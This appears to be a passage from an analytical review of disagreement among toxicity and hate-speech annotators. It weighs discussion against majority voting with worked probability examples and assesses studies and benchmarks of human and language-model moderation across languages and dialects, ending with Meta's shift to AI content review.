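The simple model of slurs that only some speakers know can also cover false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three annotators has a 0.4 chance of knowing a regional slur and a 0.1 chance of mistaking a harmless word for one. Suppose also that anyone who thinks a word is a slur, rightly or wrongly, always persuades the others.

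| The team labels the word a slur | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Real slur | 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ ≈ 35% | 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% |
| Harmless word | 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ ≈ 3% | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% |

Discussion more than doubles the share of slurs that the team catches, but it multiplies the false labels by almost ten. If 100 of 1,000 clips contained a slur, a vote would catch 35 of them and wrongly label 25 harmless clips, while discussion would catch 78 and wrongly label 244. If these rates hold, discussion makes fewer total errors only when more than about 36% of the clips contain a slur.

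The calculation assumes that the annotators' knowledge and mistakes are independent. Three people who grew up in the same city may all know a word or all not know it. In the extreme case, where their knowledge is identical, a discussion would catch the slur 40% of the time, the same as a vote.

It also assumes that persuasion always works, so it overestimates false alarms. Annotators can look a word up, or remember hearing it used as an insult, so correct claims should win more often than mistaken ones. Suppose a split team accepts a correct claim nine times in ten and a mistaken one once in ten. It would then catch 71% of the slurs and wrongly label about 3% of the harmless words, no more than a vote does. A team that always defers to its majority gets the same results as a vote, while the results of a team that defers to its most senior member depend on what that person knows.

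None of this applies to disputes about norms, such as whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable. Annotators can come to agree on such questions through discussion without correcting an error.

### Crowd workers discussing sarcasm and sentences

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues compared factual and subjective disputes. They recruited 316 crowd workers in the United States for two tasks. In the objective task, workers used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a certain place. In the subjective task, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

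Workers first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds of written chat, under invented names. Afterwards, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third answer, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if the whole group chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, so 102 of the 308 groups in the analysis were pairs.

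The paper does not give an overall share of resolved cases, but it tests whether groups split two to one settled on the original majority's label about half the time. The published statistic implies that either 63 or 73 of the 136 groups did, so at least 46% must have reached agreement. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their method discouraged groupthink, because the majority did not usually win. But the remaining groups include those that stayed divided as well as those that the lone dissenter won over, so the result would be the same if no dissenter had ever persuaded anyone.

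Groups were not significantly less likely to resolve sarcasm cases than factual ones once the analysis controlled for the reasons workers gave for disagreeing. Groups whose members blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste resolved fewer cases. Workers gave these reasons after the discussion, though, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. The odds of resolving a case were about half as high for groups of three as for pairs.

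Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy on 25 sentences from the objective task that had known answers. Workers scored significantly higher after discussing the sentences than before. They also outscored 24 people who had only reconsidered their labels and 26 who had seen how others voted but could not talk to them. Neither of these smaller groups improved detectably. If the same holds for toxicity, the individual review used by Bell and colleagues, in which annotators look at the majority vote on their own, is useful mainly for choosing what to discuss.

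The gain in accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the scores left out workers who ended with "irresolvable", who may have been struggling with the hardest sentences. The bonus could also have encouraged people to give in, because workers had been offered 50 cents for each case in which everyone in the group chose the correct answer.

Groups were more likely to agree on the wrong answer when members thought that a case needed someone with more expertise. They were also less likely to be right when everyone wrote about the same amount than when one person wrote much more, perhaps because that person had noticed something and explained it to the others. Both estimates rest on few cases and only just reach statistical significance.

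These results apply best to toxicity disputes in which someone has overlooked a word or misread a written rule, because the objective task had such a rule and workers said they went back to it. They apply less well to regional slurs, because nearly all the workers were native English speakers in one country and the answers didn't depend on dialect or local politics. The finding about expertise suggests that a group lacking the relevant knowledge may still reach agreement. The sarcasm task is the closer match for disputes about norms, but it had no correct labels, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement on sarcasm was an improvement.

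### Discussions about toxic language

Chen and Zhang (2023) tested discussion on toxicity itself in *Judgment Sieve*. Annotators rated 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages by marking a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean annotators are sure but disagree. Bell and colleagues draw a similar distinction with their labels "Cannot say" and "No consensus".

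Small groups then discussed comments in a chat room and wrote guidelines for settling similar cases. Annotators who received these guidelines rated the comments again. Disagreement fell by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth of the comments, a modest effect on only five comments. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because comments chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time.

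Chen and Zhang also tried showing annotators the earlier comment that each comment was replying to. This reduced their uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of comments by 25.7%, but raised disagreement across all comments by 3.5%. Annotators who had been unsure about a comment could now form a definite opinion, and their opinions differed. Giving annotators more context can therefore reveal differences in their norms.

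Agreement rises more easily when the same people relabel the items they have just discussed. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), computer science students labelled sentences from reviews of scientific papers, and Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.63 after they discussed their disagreements. They had agreed on a rule that a word is assertive, not toxic, if it fits none of the listed kinds of emotive language and removing it would weaken the criticism. A written rule like this is useful because others can apply it and object to it.

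The team then chose the two annotators who agreed most to label 300 more sentences, and kept the 277 on which their labels matched. This procedure selects for agreement through discussion, the choice of annotators and the choice of sentences. It would have produced the same agreement if the two annotators had shared a misunderstanding.

Rizvi (2025) gives more direct evidence of how the presence of others affects annotators. For one chapter of *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, six people labelled social media posts for hostility towards autistic people, first alone and later in pairs on a video call. When others were present, they felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. In an earlier round, half of them had labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. With others present,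 they labelled these sentences only as explicitly anti-autistic.

This could be conformity, since annotators may not want to seem tolerant of prejudice in front of colleagues. But they had also learned more about the subject by then. They first labelled a sentence about autistic children's "atypical response" to other people's fear as implicitly ableist, then as explicitly ableist after discussing the belief that there is one normal kind of brain. They had gained a concept and lowered their threshold at the same time, so we can't tell from the changed label how much each contributed. The group was also small, and the labelling scheme kept changing between rounds.

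Schaekermann and colleagues, Chen and Zhang, and Rizvi did not test whether annotators defer to people of higher rank. Annotators in the chat rooms used pseudonyms or no names, so they could not see each other's rank. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which jurors who had to be unanimous changed their minds more often and were more confident in the verdict. Annotators' confidence after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that they chose the right label.

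### Two reviews that reached opposite conclusions

Another approach is to review disputed labels to find out what went wrong. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) did this for *Multilingual HateCheck*, which contains 36,582 test sentences in ten languages. One expert per language wrote the sentences and decided whether each was hateful. Three native speakers then labelled every sentence under prescriptive guidelines. At least two of the three disagreed with the expert on 6.7% of sentences overall, ranging from 0.7% in Italian to 21.2% in French.

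The experts reviewed these disputes and attributed the vast majority to annotators not following the guidelines. For example, annotators often labelled abuse of people in a certain profession as hateful, although the definition covered only protected groups. Either discussion or a reminder of the rule could correct such mistakes.

Schouten and colleagues (2026) found few plain errors when they reviewed English comments in *ToxiREX*, their dataset of Reddit threads. Three annotators per language had judged whether each comment might be toxic, with the following agreement:

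| Language | Annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Students | 0.60 |
| Spanish | Students | 0.53 |
| Arabic | Students | 0.42 |
| English | Experts | 0.35 |
| German | Students | 0.32 |
| Dutch | Experts | 0.32 |

The experts did not agree with each other more than the students did, though each team labelled different comments. The Arabic team's members came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, so differences in dialect may have lowered its agreement score.

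Annotators who found a toxic implication in a comment also had to say who the comment was about and what it claimed about them. The review covered 47 English comments in which all three annotators had found such an implication. The annotators corrected their own errors, then classified the remaining differences. The table counts each comment once, by its most serious kind of disagreement, using numbers calculated from the paper's percentages.

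| Result of the review | Comments |
|---|---|
| Identical answers from the start | 2 |
| Errors only | 3 |
| Different answers that were all correct | 15 |
| Different readings that the annotators considered valid | 17 |
| At least one disagreement that fitted none of these | 10 |

Three annotators gave different but compatible answers about a comment that discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake because President Erdoğan had abandoned secularism. One recorded the main implication as harm to Muslim Turks, another as bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and the third as bad behaviour by his government. The comment supports all three answers, so a meeting that forced the annotators to choose one would have discarded correct answers.

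Schouten and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the disagreements were fundamental. This holds for each question taken separately, with fundamental disagreements on 0 to 9% of comments, but 10 of the 47 comments had one on at least one question.

*Multilingual HateCheck* uses a fixed rule and sentences written to be clear. It also leaves out some of the hardest cases, reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of its languages. The *ToxiREX* review, by contrast, concerned what real comments implied. It excluded any comment whose toxicity was in dispute, so it cannot show that disagreements about toxicity itself are mostly valid.

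The choice of reviewers may matter as much. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, experts compared their own labels with those of crowd workers and mostly blamed the crowd workers for the disagreements. In *ToxiREX*, annotators reviewed their own and their colleagues' labels and mostly found them reasonable. Both judgements may be right, but each favoured the people who made it. Judgements from outside reviewers who didn't know who had chosen each label would be more convincing.

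### The case against forced agreement

The strongest case against forced agreement is that a team of three usually cannot tell which disagreements are errors, and making everyone agree destroys the evidence that would let someone else find out. This holds even if some annotators are careless and some opinions are better than others. A vote leaves the original labels on file, but a discussion can change them, so that a divided team later appears unanimous. The annotators who give way may also be the ones who know most. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that this is a particular risk when the group under attack is a minority among the annotators.

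In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) oppose what they call forced harmonisation. They collected five labels for each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. To screen out careless annotators, they mixed in tweets with known answers and removed anyone who got more than 30% of these wrong. Even so, the annotators were unanimous on only about 42% of tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. Many of the close cases were rhetorical questions, general expressions of anger or remarks that needed more context.

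They then tested whether the labels from close votes were better than chance. They trained classifiers on 900 tweets at a time and scored them with F1.

| Training tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 0.639 |
| Three to two, with the labels replaced at random | 0.505 |

The labels from close votes clearly contain information, and labelling such cases at random would lose it. But adding these tweets to the other two sets lowered the score slightly, from 0.755 to 0.745. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether the two outvoted annotators had a valid view or had misread the tweet, since the majority's label would beat a random one either way. Leonardelli and colleagues' own reading of the tweets is better evidence of real differences in interpretation.

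In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tried to rule out misreading as the cause of annotators' disagreements. They analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

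HateXplain's annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. On posts disputed between hate speech and offensive language, the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels, evidently because they had different thresholds for hate speech.

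This is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but not that they knew enough to label correctly. Two people can highlight the same slur when only one knows how hostile it is, or when one has misunderstood the definition of hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split could still contain a mistake. HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds, so the "minority" in the paper's title refers to outvoted annotators, who may or may not belong to a minority group.

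The 42.6% is also less striking because an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of two-way disputes in each pair. "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so annotators can disagree about it in two ways, and a high rate of disagreement on offensive posts is unsurprising.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched 80% of the labels on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones, and its average confidence was 71% when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones. They describe this as false certainty inherited from the vote, and the confidence figure supports them. The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because they scored the classifier against the same majority labels that they consider unreliable. When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one matches the majority only 67% of the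 time.

### Why moderators need one answer

A platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up, even when only two of three annotators called it hateful. Users also need similar comments to get similar treatment, which is impossible if each moderator applies a personal threshold. Chen and Zhang argue that in group decisions in general, keeping a record of uncertainty is useful, but someone who has to act often needs to reduce it.

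The reply is right about decisions, but that doesn't mean a dataset needs only one label for each item. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, a study of 11,021 Turkish tweets, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) list several ways to combine separate labels into one answer. A developer can take the most lenient label, the most severe one or the average, and can give more weight to annotators who were more confident. For a yes-or-no label, taking the most severe answer means that an item is labelled "Yes" if any annotator says "Yes". In the opening calculation, this would catch 78% of slurs and wrongly label 27% of harmless words. Discussion gives the same result when any one annotator can persuade the rest, but it requires a meeting.

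*Jury Learning* (2022) lets content moderators choose whose judgements should count. They specify the makeup of a jury, for example by including more members of the group that a comment targets, and a model trained on individual annotators' labels predicts the jury's verdict. The platform still gets one answer, but whose view prevails becomes an explicit policy that people can criticise, instead of a side effect of who was on the annotation team.

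Three separate labels also give very little information about how opinion is divided among all speakers of a language. A result of two "toxic" and one "non-toxic" has a probability of about 38% whether 50% or 80% of the speakers would call the item toxic. Dehghan and colleagues chose not to model the full spread of opinion because it would have taken many more annotators than they had.

A developer should not preserve every disagreement between annotators. If a rule covers only protected groups and an annotator applies it to politicians, keeping that label as a valid perspective would only make enforcement less consistent. The case against forcing annotators to agree is strongest when they disagree about norms or when nobody knows why they disagree.

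### Keeping the labels from before and after

A compromise is to hold the discussion but keep the disaggregated labels, meaning each annotator's own label, from before and after it, with a short reason for any change. The four invented clips below each started with two votes for "No" and one for "Yes", so a majority vote before the discussion would have labelled them all non-toxic.

| Labels before | Labels after | Recorded reason |
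|---|---|---|
| No, No, Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | The word is a slur in Argentina, and the others confirmed it |
| No, No, Yes | No, No, No | The third annotator had misheard the word |
| No, No, Yes | No, No, Yes | They disagree about whether friends may use the word |
| No, No, Yes | No, No, No | None given |

A developer could use the first two final labels with some confidence and treat the third as a real difference of opinion. The fourth is doubtful, because the annotator may have noticed a mistake or merely given in to the group. If only the final labels were kept, the second and fourth clips would both look like unanimous decisions.

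Some projects already keep part of this record. Schaekermann and colleagues published workers' labels from before and after discussion, along with the chats. Röttger and colleagues published every annotator's labels for *Multilingual HateCheck* and marked the cases where the majority disagreed with the expert.

For a record of first and final labels to be reliable, annotators should give their first labels before any meeting about the items, which did not always happen in Bell and colleagues' study. They should also give their final labels privately, as Schaekermann and colleagues' workers did, because someone may agree aloud to end an argument without changing their mind.

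The main drawback of checking whether the same person always gives way is the risk to privacy, because researchers need to link that person's labels across items. Leonardelli and colleagues left worker IDs out of their dataset so that nobody could infer individual annotators' preferences. Removing names would not protect a team of three whose members are listed as authors. Such a team could publish the reasons and final labels openly and give the linked records only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

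With linked records, a team could also test for the effect of rank by randomly assigning half of its disputed clips to an ordinary meeting and half to a written discussion under pseudonyms. If junior annotators deferred to senior ones more often in the meetings, and outside speakers of the language did not find the meetings' labels more accurate, rank would probably be the reason they deferred.

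## What classifiers and language models take from these labels

A classifier trained on gold labels learns to predict the label that the same kind of team would give a new text. It therefore picks up the team's gaps in knowledge and its threshold for calling something toxic.

### How a classifier learns the majority's threshold

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Suppose the classifier gives a text a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the gold label $y$ is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The usual loss is

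$$-y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$$

If a share $q$ of many similar training texts have the label "toxic", the average loss on those texts is lowest when the score $s$ equals $q$. The score is therefore an estimate of how often such texts get the gold label "toxic".

Some posts use a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. If 20% of the community that reclaimed the slur and 70% of outsiders would call these posts toxic, and one annotator in ten belongs to that community, a randomly chosen annotator would call such a post toxic with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65.

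| Who labels the posts | One annotator says "toxic" | Majority of three says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | 65% | 72% |
| Community members only | 20% | 10% |

A classifier trained on the mixed pool's majority votes would score these posts at about 0.72, and one trained on the community's votes at about 0.10. A platform that removes everything scored above 0.5 would delete the posts if it used the first classifier and keep them if it used the second. Having the mixed pool label more posts would only make the estimate of 0.72 more precise. Using 25 annotators per post instead of three would raise that score to 0.94 without any change in the annotators' opinions.

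### MODELCITIZENS

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) built the *ModelCitizens* dataset to compare labels from targeted groups with labels from outsiders. They took 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of machine-written remarks about minorities. Each statement was about women or about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people. GPT-4o wrote a preceding comment and a reply for each statement, in one harmful and one harmless version. In one example, "All asians love kung fu movies" follows a question about whether the claim is true, and the reply praises the films. After discarding poor contexts, the team had 6,822 posts.

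Three members of the target group and three outsiders rated, from 1 to 5, whether each post would be toxic to that group, so the outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions. Scores above 3 counted as toxic. In total, 828 people in the United States gave about 40,000 ratings.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these disagreements, outsiders saw toxicity where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw.

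Suvarna and colleagues did not compare these splits with splits between random teams. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight groups. If opinion varies smoothly from post to post, two teams of three from a single population with that much agreement would still disagree on roughly 18 to 26% of posts, so much of the 27.5% is probably ordinary disagreement. But chance would not make the disagreements lean in one direction, so the lean is better evidence of a real difference than the overall rate of disagreement.

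The team tested existing systems on 669 posts, treating the insiders' labels as correct. It also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three versions of the labels.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
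| Llama 3.1 8B trained on merged labels | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on insiders' labels | 75.2% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so labelling every post harmless would score around 60%, slightly better than Perspective. Training a small model on insiders' labels raised its score by 10.9 points, above o4-mini's. But training on outsiders' labels alone raised it by 8 points, so most of the gain came from training on this kind of post rather than from knowledge that only insiders had.

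Suvarna and colleagues argue that merging insiders' and outsiders' labels dilutes the insiders' signal. The gap between merged and insiders' labels is 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669, which is too small to be evidence of dilution. But this small gap doesn't show that ordinary majority votes are harmless, because insiders supplied half of the merged votes here and would supply far fewer in most datasets. The gap between insiders' and outsiders' labels, about 19 posts, is more convincing.

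The trained model's average F1 on three other datasets also rose, from 64.7 to 68.0. This gain is much smaller than the one on its own test posts, although the two results are in different measures.

### High accuracy with low agreement

Recruiting annotators who know the culture is slow, so developers have a reason to use a language model instead. In CREHate, GPT-4 matched a country's labels about as often as people from another country did, which is weak evidence that it could replace a local annotator.

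De Wynter and colleagues tested ten models in May 2024 on the RTP-LX prompts that native speakers had rated. The models' accuracy looked acceptable. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, matched the human labels most often but ranked second-to-last on weighted kappa. GPT-4 Turbo had the best kappa, about 0.22 below the human annotators' average of 0.62. Even this comparison favours the model, because its answers were scored against merged labels, which are less noisy than the individual ratings used to calculate the human average.

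A skewed dataset makes this combination possible. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts contain a microaggression, a subtle slight such as "where are you really from?". Model A always answers "absent". Model B finds 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 12 others.

| | Accuracy | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Model B | 86% | 74% | 0.46 |

Model A wins on accuracy without having detected anything.

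All ten models were poor at detecting microaggressions, and they also had difficulty with bias and identity attacks. They did better on violence, sexual content and insults, which are more often explicit in the wording. They tended not to use the middle level of the three-level scales, which depends most on local knowledge. Some models also labelled harmless text as harmful. Gemma 2B was the worst, mislabelling up to 40% of harmless sentence endings.

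### Predictions of local labels in 2026

Those models are long out of date. In late 2026 Šuppa and Kopčan tested eleven specialised decision models on RTP-LX's labels from 38 locales. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over items:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to level $k$ for item $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct level and 0 for the others. Skill then compares the model with a reference:

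$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier of the model}}{\text{Brier of the reference}}$$

For RTP-LX, the reference prediction is the same for every text in a locale: the base rates, or the share of that locale's items at each level. A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than the base rates.

Suppose that 70% of items are at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. The reference has a Brier score of 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46. A model that is right 75% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 100% scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, for a skill of −0.09. The model is more accurate than always guessing level 1, which is right 70% of the time, but its skill is negative because it is overconfident.

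| Model | Skill on RTP-LX | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 0.071 | ±0.047 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 0.070 | ±0.046 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 0.051 | ±0.041 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | −0.018 | ±0.047 |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | −0.101 | ±0.051 |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | −0.229 | ±0.061 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general-purpose) | −0.336 | ±0.073 |
| Solar Decide (Upstage) | −0.568 | ±0.078 |

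The best model's squared error was only about 7% lower than the reference's. Several of these models did far better on other tasks, so general weakness alone does not explain the result.

Missing cultural knowledge is only one possible cause. The reference uses each locale's base rates, so a model could interpret every text correctly and still be at a disadvantage because it lacks information about how strict the three local annotators were. No model can predict the quirks of three particular people, either. The Brier score also counts an error of one level as heavily as an error of four. When Šuppa and Kopčan used a score that takes the order of the levels into account, GPT-6 Luna rose from fifth place to second among the ten hosted models.

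The only general-purpose models with RTP-LX scores are two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The study used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to translate instructions and check the translations, but did not score either model. It also left out Google's Gemini models. These results therefore can't show how well the strongest general-purpose models would predict local labels.

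### Sixty varieties and one Bengali speaker

Language models must also handle dialects, which most datasets barely cover. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) produced versions of ToxiGen's English sentences in 60 varieties from ten language clusters, including Arabic, Finnish and Kurdish. They made most of these versions with machine translation and rule-based dialect tools. To add natural speech, they had a speaker from Dhaka record the Bengali sentences in casual wording, then transcribed the recordings with speech recognition software.

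Three small models then rated the toxicity of each version. Faisal and colleagues report average scores of 99.4% for consistency across standard languages, 96.2% for consistency between dialects and their standard variety, and 49.2% for agreement with human labels. They conclude that agreement with people is the weakest area, and they kept that conclusion in the version of the paper published in 2025.

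The three percentages are hard to rank because they measure different things. Consistency across languages is one minus the variance of the accuracy scores, so a model with 30% accuracy in one language and 70% in another would still get 96%. Dialect consistency compares overall accuracy, not answers to individual sentences. A model that correctly labelled one half of the sentences in standard Finnish and only the other half in a dialect would score 100%. The human labels were given to the original English sentences, so the 49.2% doesn't measure agreement with speakers of the varieties. If a translation softened an insult, a model that rated it as less toxic would lose points.

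Counting how often a model changes its answer avoids the problem with averages. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) did this for hate speech with four models, and found that dialect features changed the answers more often than an explicit statement of the speaker's linguistic identity. Larger models changed their answers less often. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models in 25 languages on five tasks that were not specific to toxicity. A model's verdicts in different languages agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3, and neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved this.

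### Singlish labels from three language models

Speakers of Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks. Most moderation systems treat the phrase as a sign of suicide risk. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench to measure such failures. It has 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364 texts.

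People checked each stage, but language models did most of the labelling:

1. The team collected comments from local forums, rewrote some as requests to an AI system, and had language models invent more texts that would fool existing filters. A human reviewer discarded those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.
2. Six experts fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples. The team used these to choose three of six candidate language models, whose majority vote then labelled the whole set.
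3. Language professionals in Singapore agreed on 20 reference translations for each language. GPT-4o mini used these as examples to translate the rest, and other experts rated a sample. The translations kept the Singlish labels.

To choose the models, Chua and colleagues removed one expert at a time and checked whether the model or that expert agreed better with the other five. Ties counted in the model's favour. The three chosen models reached kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 with the experts' consensus, so they can evidently reproduce common judgements about Singlish. But like HateDay's pilot rounds, the test can penalise local knowledge. If only one expert recognises an insult, a model that misses it agrees better with the other five than that expert does. Fifty examples are also too few to cover many rare insults.

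The team tested 13 moderation systems and scored them with F1. A selection shows how widely the results varied.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

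An F1 of 0.6 means the Amazon system caught only about three of the roughly 1,000 unsafe Chinese texts, a failure that could not be predicted from its Singlish score.

Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a system that flagged every text would reach an F1 of 2 × 0.766 / 1.766, or about 87, above the average of all 13 systems. F1 doesn't count harmless texts that a system correctly leaves unflagged, so a high score doesn't show that the system understands harmless Singlish. The test is also harder for some systems than others, because the team had used four of the 13, including Amazon's, to find texts that filters misclassify.

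### Gaps in the tests

Most languages have no equivalent of RabakBench. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and ten general ability benchmarks. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focused mainly on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few research tools, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks did. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consisted entirely of native-written material.

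Eighteen of the safety benchmarks made no real allowance for dialects or for switching between languages. Only five benchmarks systematically measured false alarms. Failing to measure them matters most for language that is uncommon in a system's training data. In one cited study, a filter that blocks statistically unusual text stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages. That filter would have scored well on a benchmark containing only harmful requests.

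Classifiers sometimes performed well despite scarce data. In a comparison of hate speech classifiers for four languages, the best F1 was 0.85 for Bodo, a language of northeast India with the fewest resources of the four, and 0.81 for English. Bodo's annotators also agreed more than the English annotators (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 against 0.37), and the Bodo posts were easier on average. Careful labelling may have helped, but easier posts would also raise both F1 and agreement.

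The review's scores are approximate. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, exact agreement was 51%, and agreement on dialect coverage was among the lowest. The authors then tightened the definitions and corrected the scores. A one-point difference between benchmarks means little, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a shortage as large as the one for dialects.

### Meta's replacement of human moderators

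These gaps matter in practice when a platform lets a model decide. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had already moved about half of its human review requests to language models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Meta planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) adds that Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions.

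The moderators' decisions serve as labels, so the model can inherit the moderators' thresholds and blind spots. The model also needs new labels, because slurs and political nicknames keep changing. If Meta employs fewer moderators who know a language, it will have fewer recent decisions to teach the model new insults.

In November the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rules, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The employees gave no error rates and may have had reasons to resent the change.

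Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violating content, and found 10% more violations. Users can also appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 95% of human moderators' mistakes occur in a few large languages and that AI reduces these by 20%. Mistakes in all the other languages could then more than double, and the total would still fall by 13%. Only separate figures for each language would rule this out. The total also depends on what counts as a mistake. If Meta checks the systems against the majority view of reviewers who don't know that "peaceful" can be a slur for Muslims, a model that lets the slur through will count as correct.

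Appeals can correct only some of these errors. Someone whose harmless post is removed can appeal, though employees told the Guardian that getting help had become harder. If an insult is missed, there is no removal to appeal, and it will stay up unless someone who understands it reports it and the next reviewer, human or AI, also understands it.
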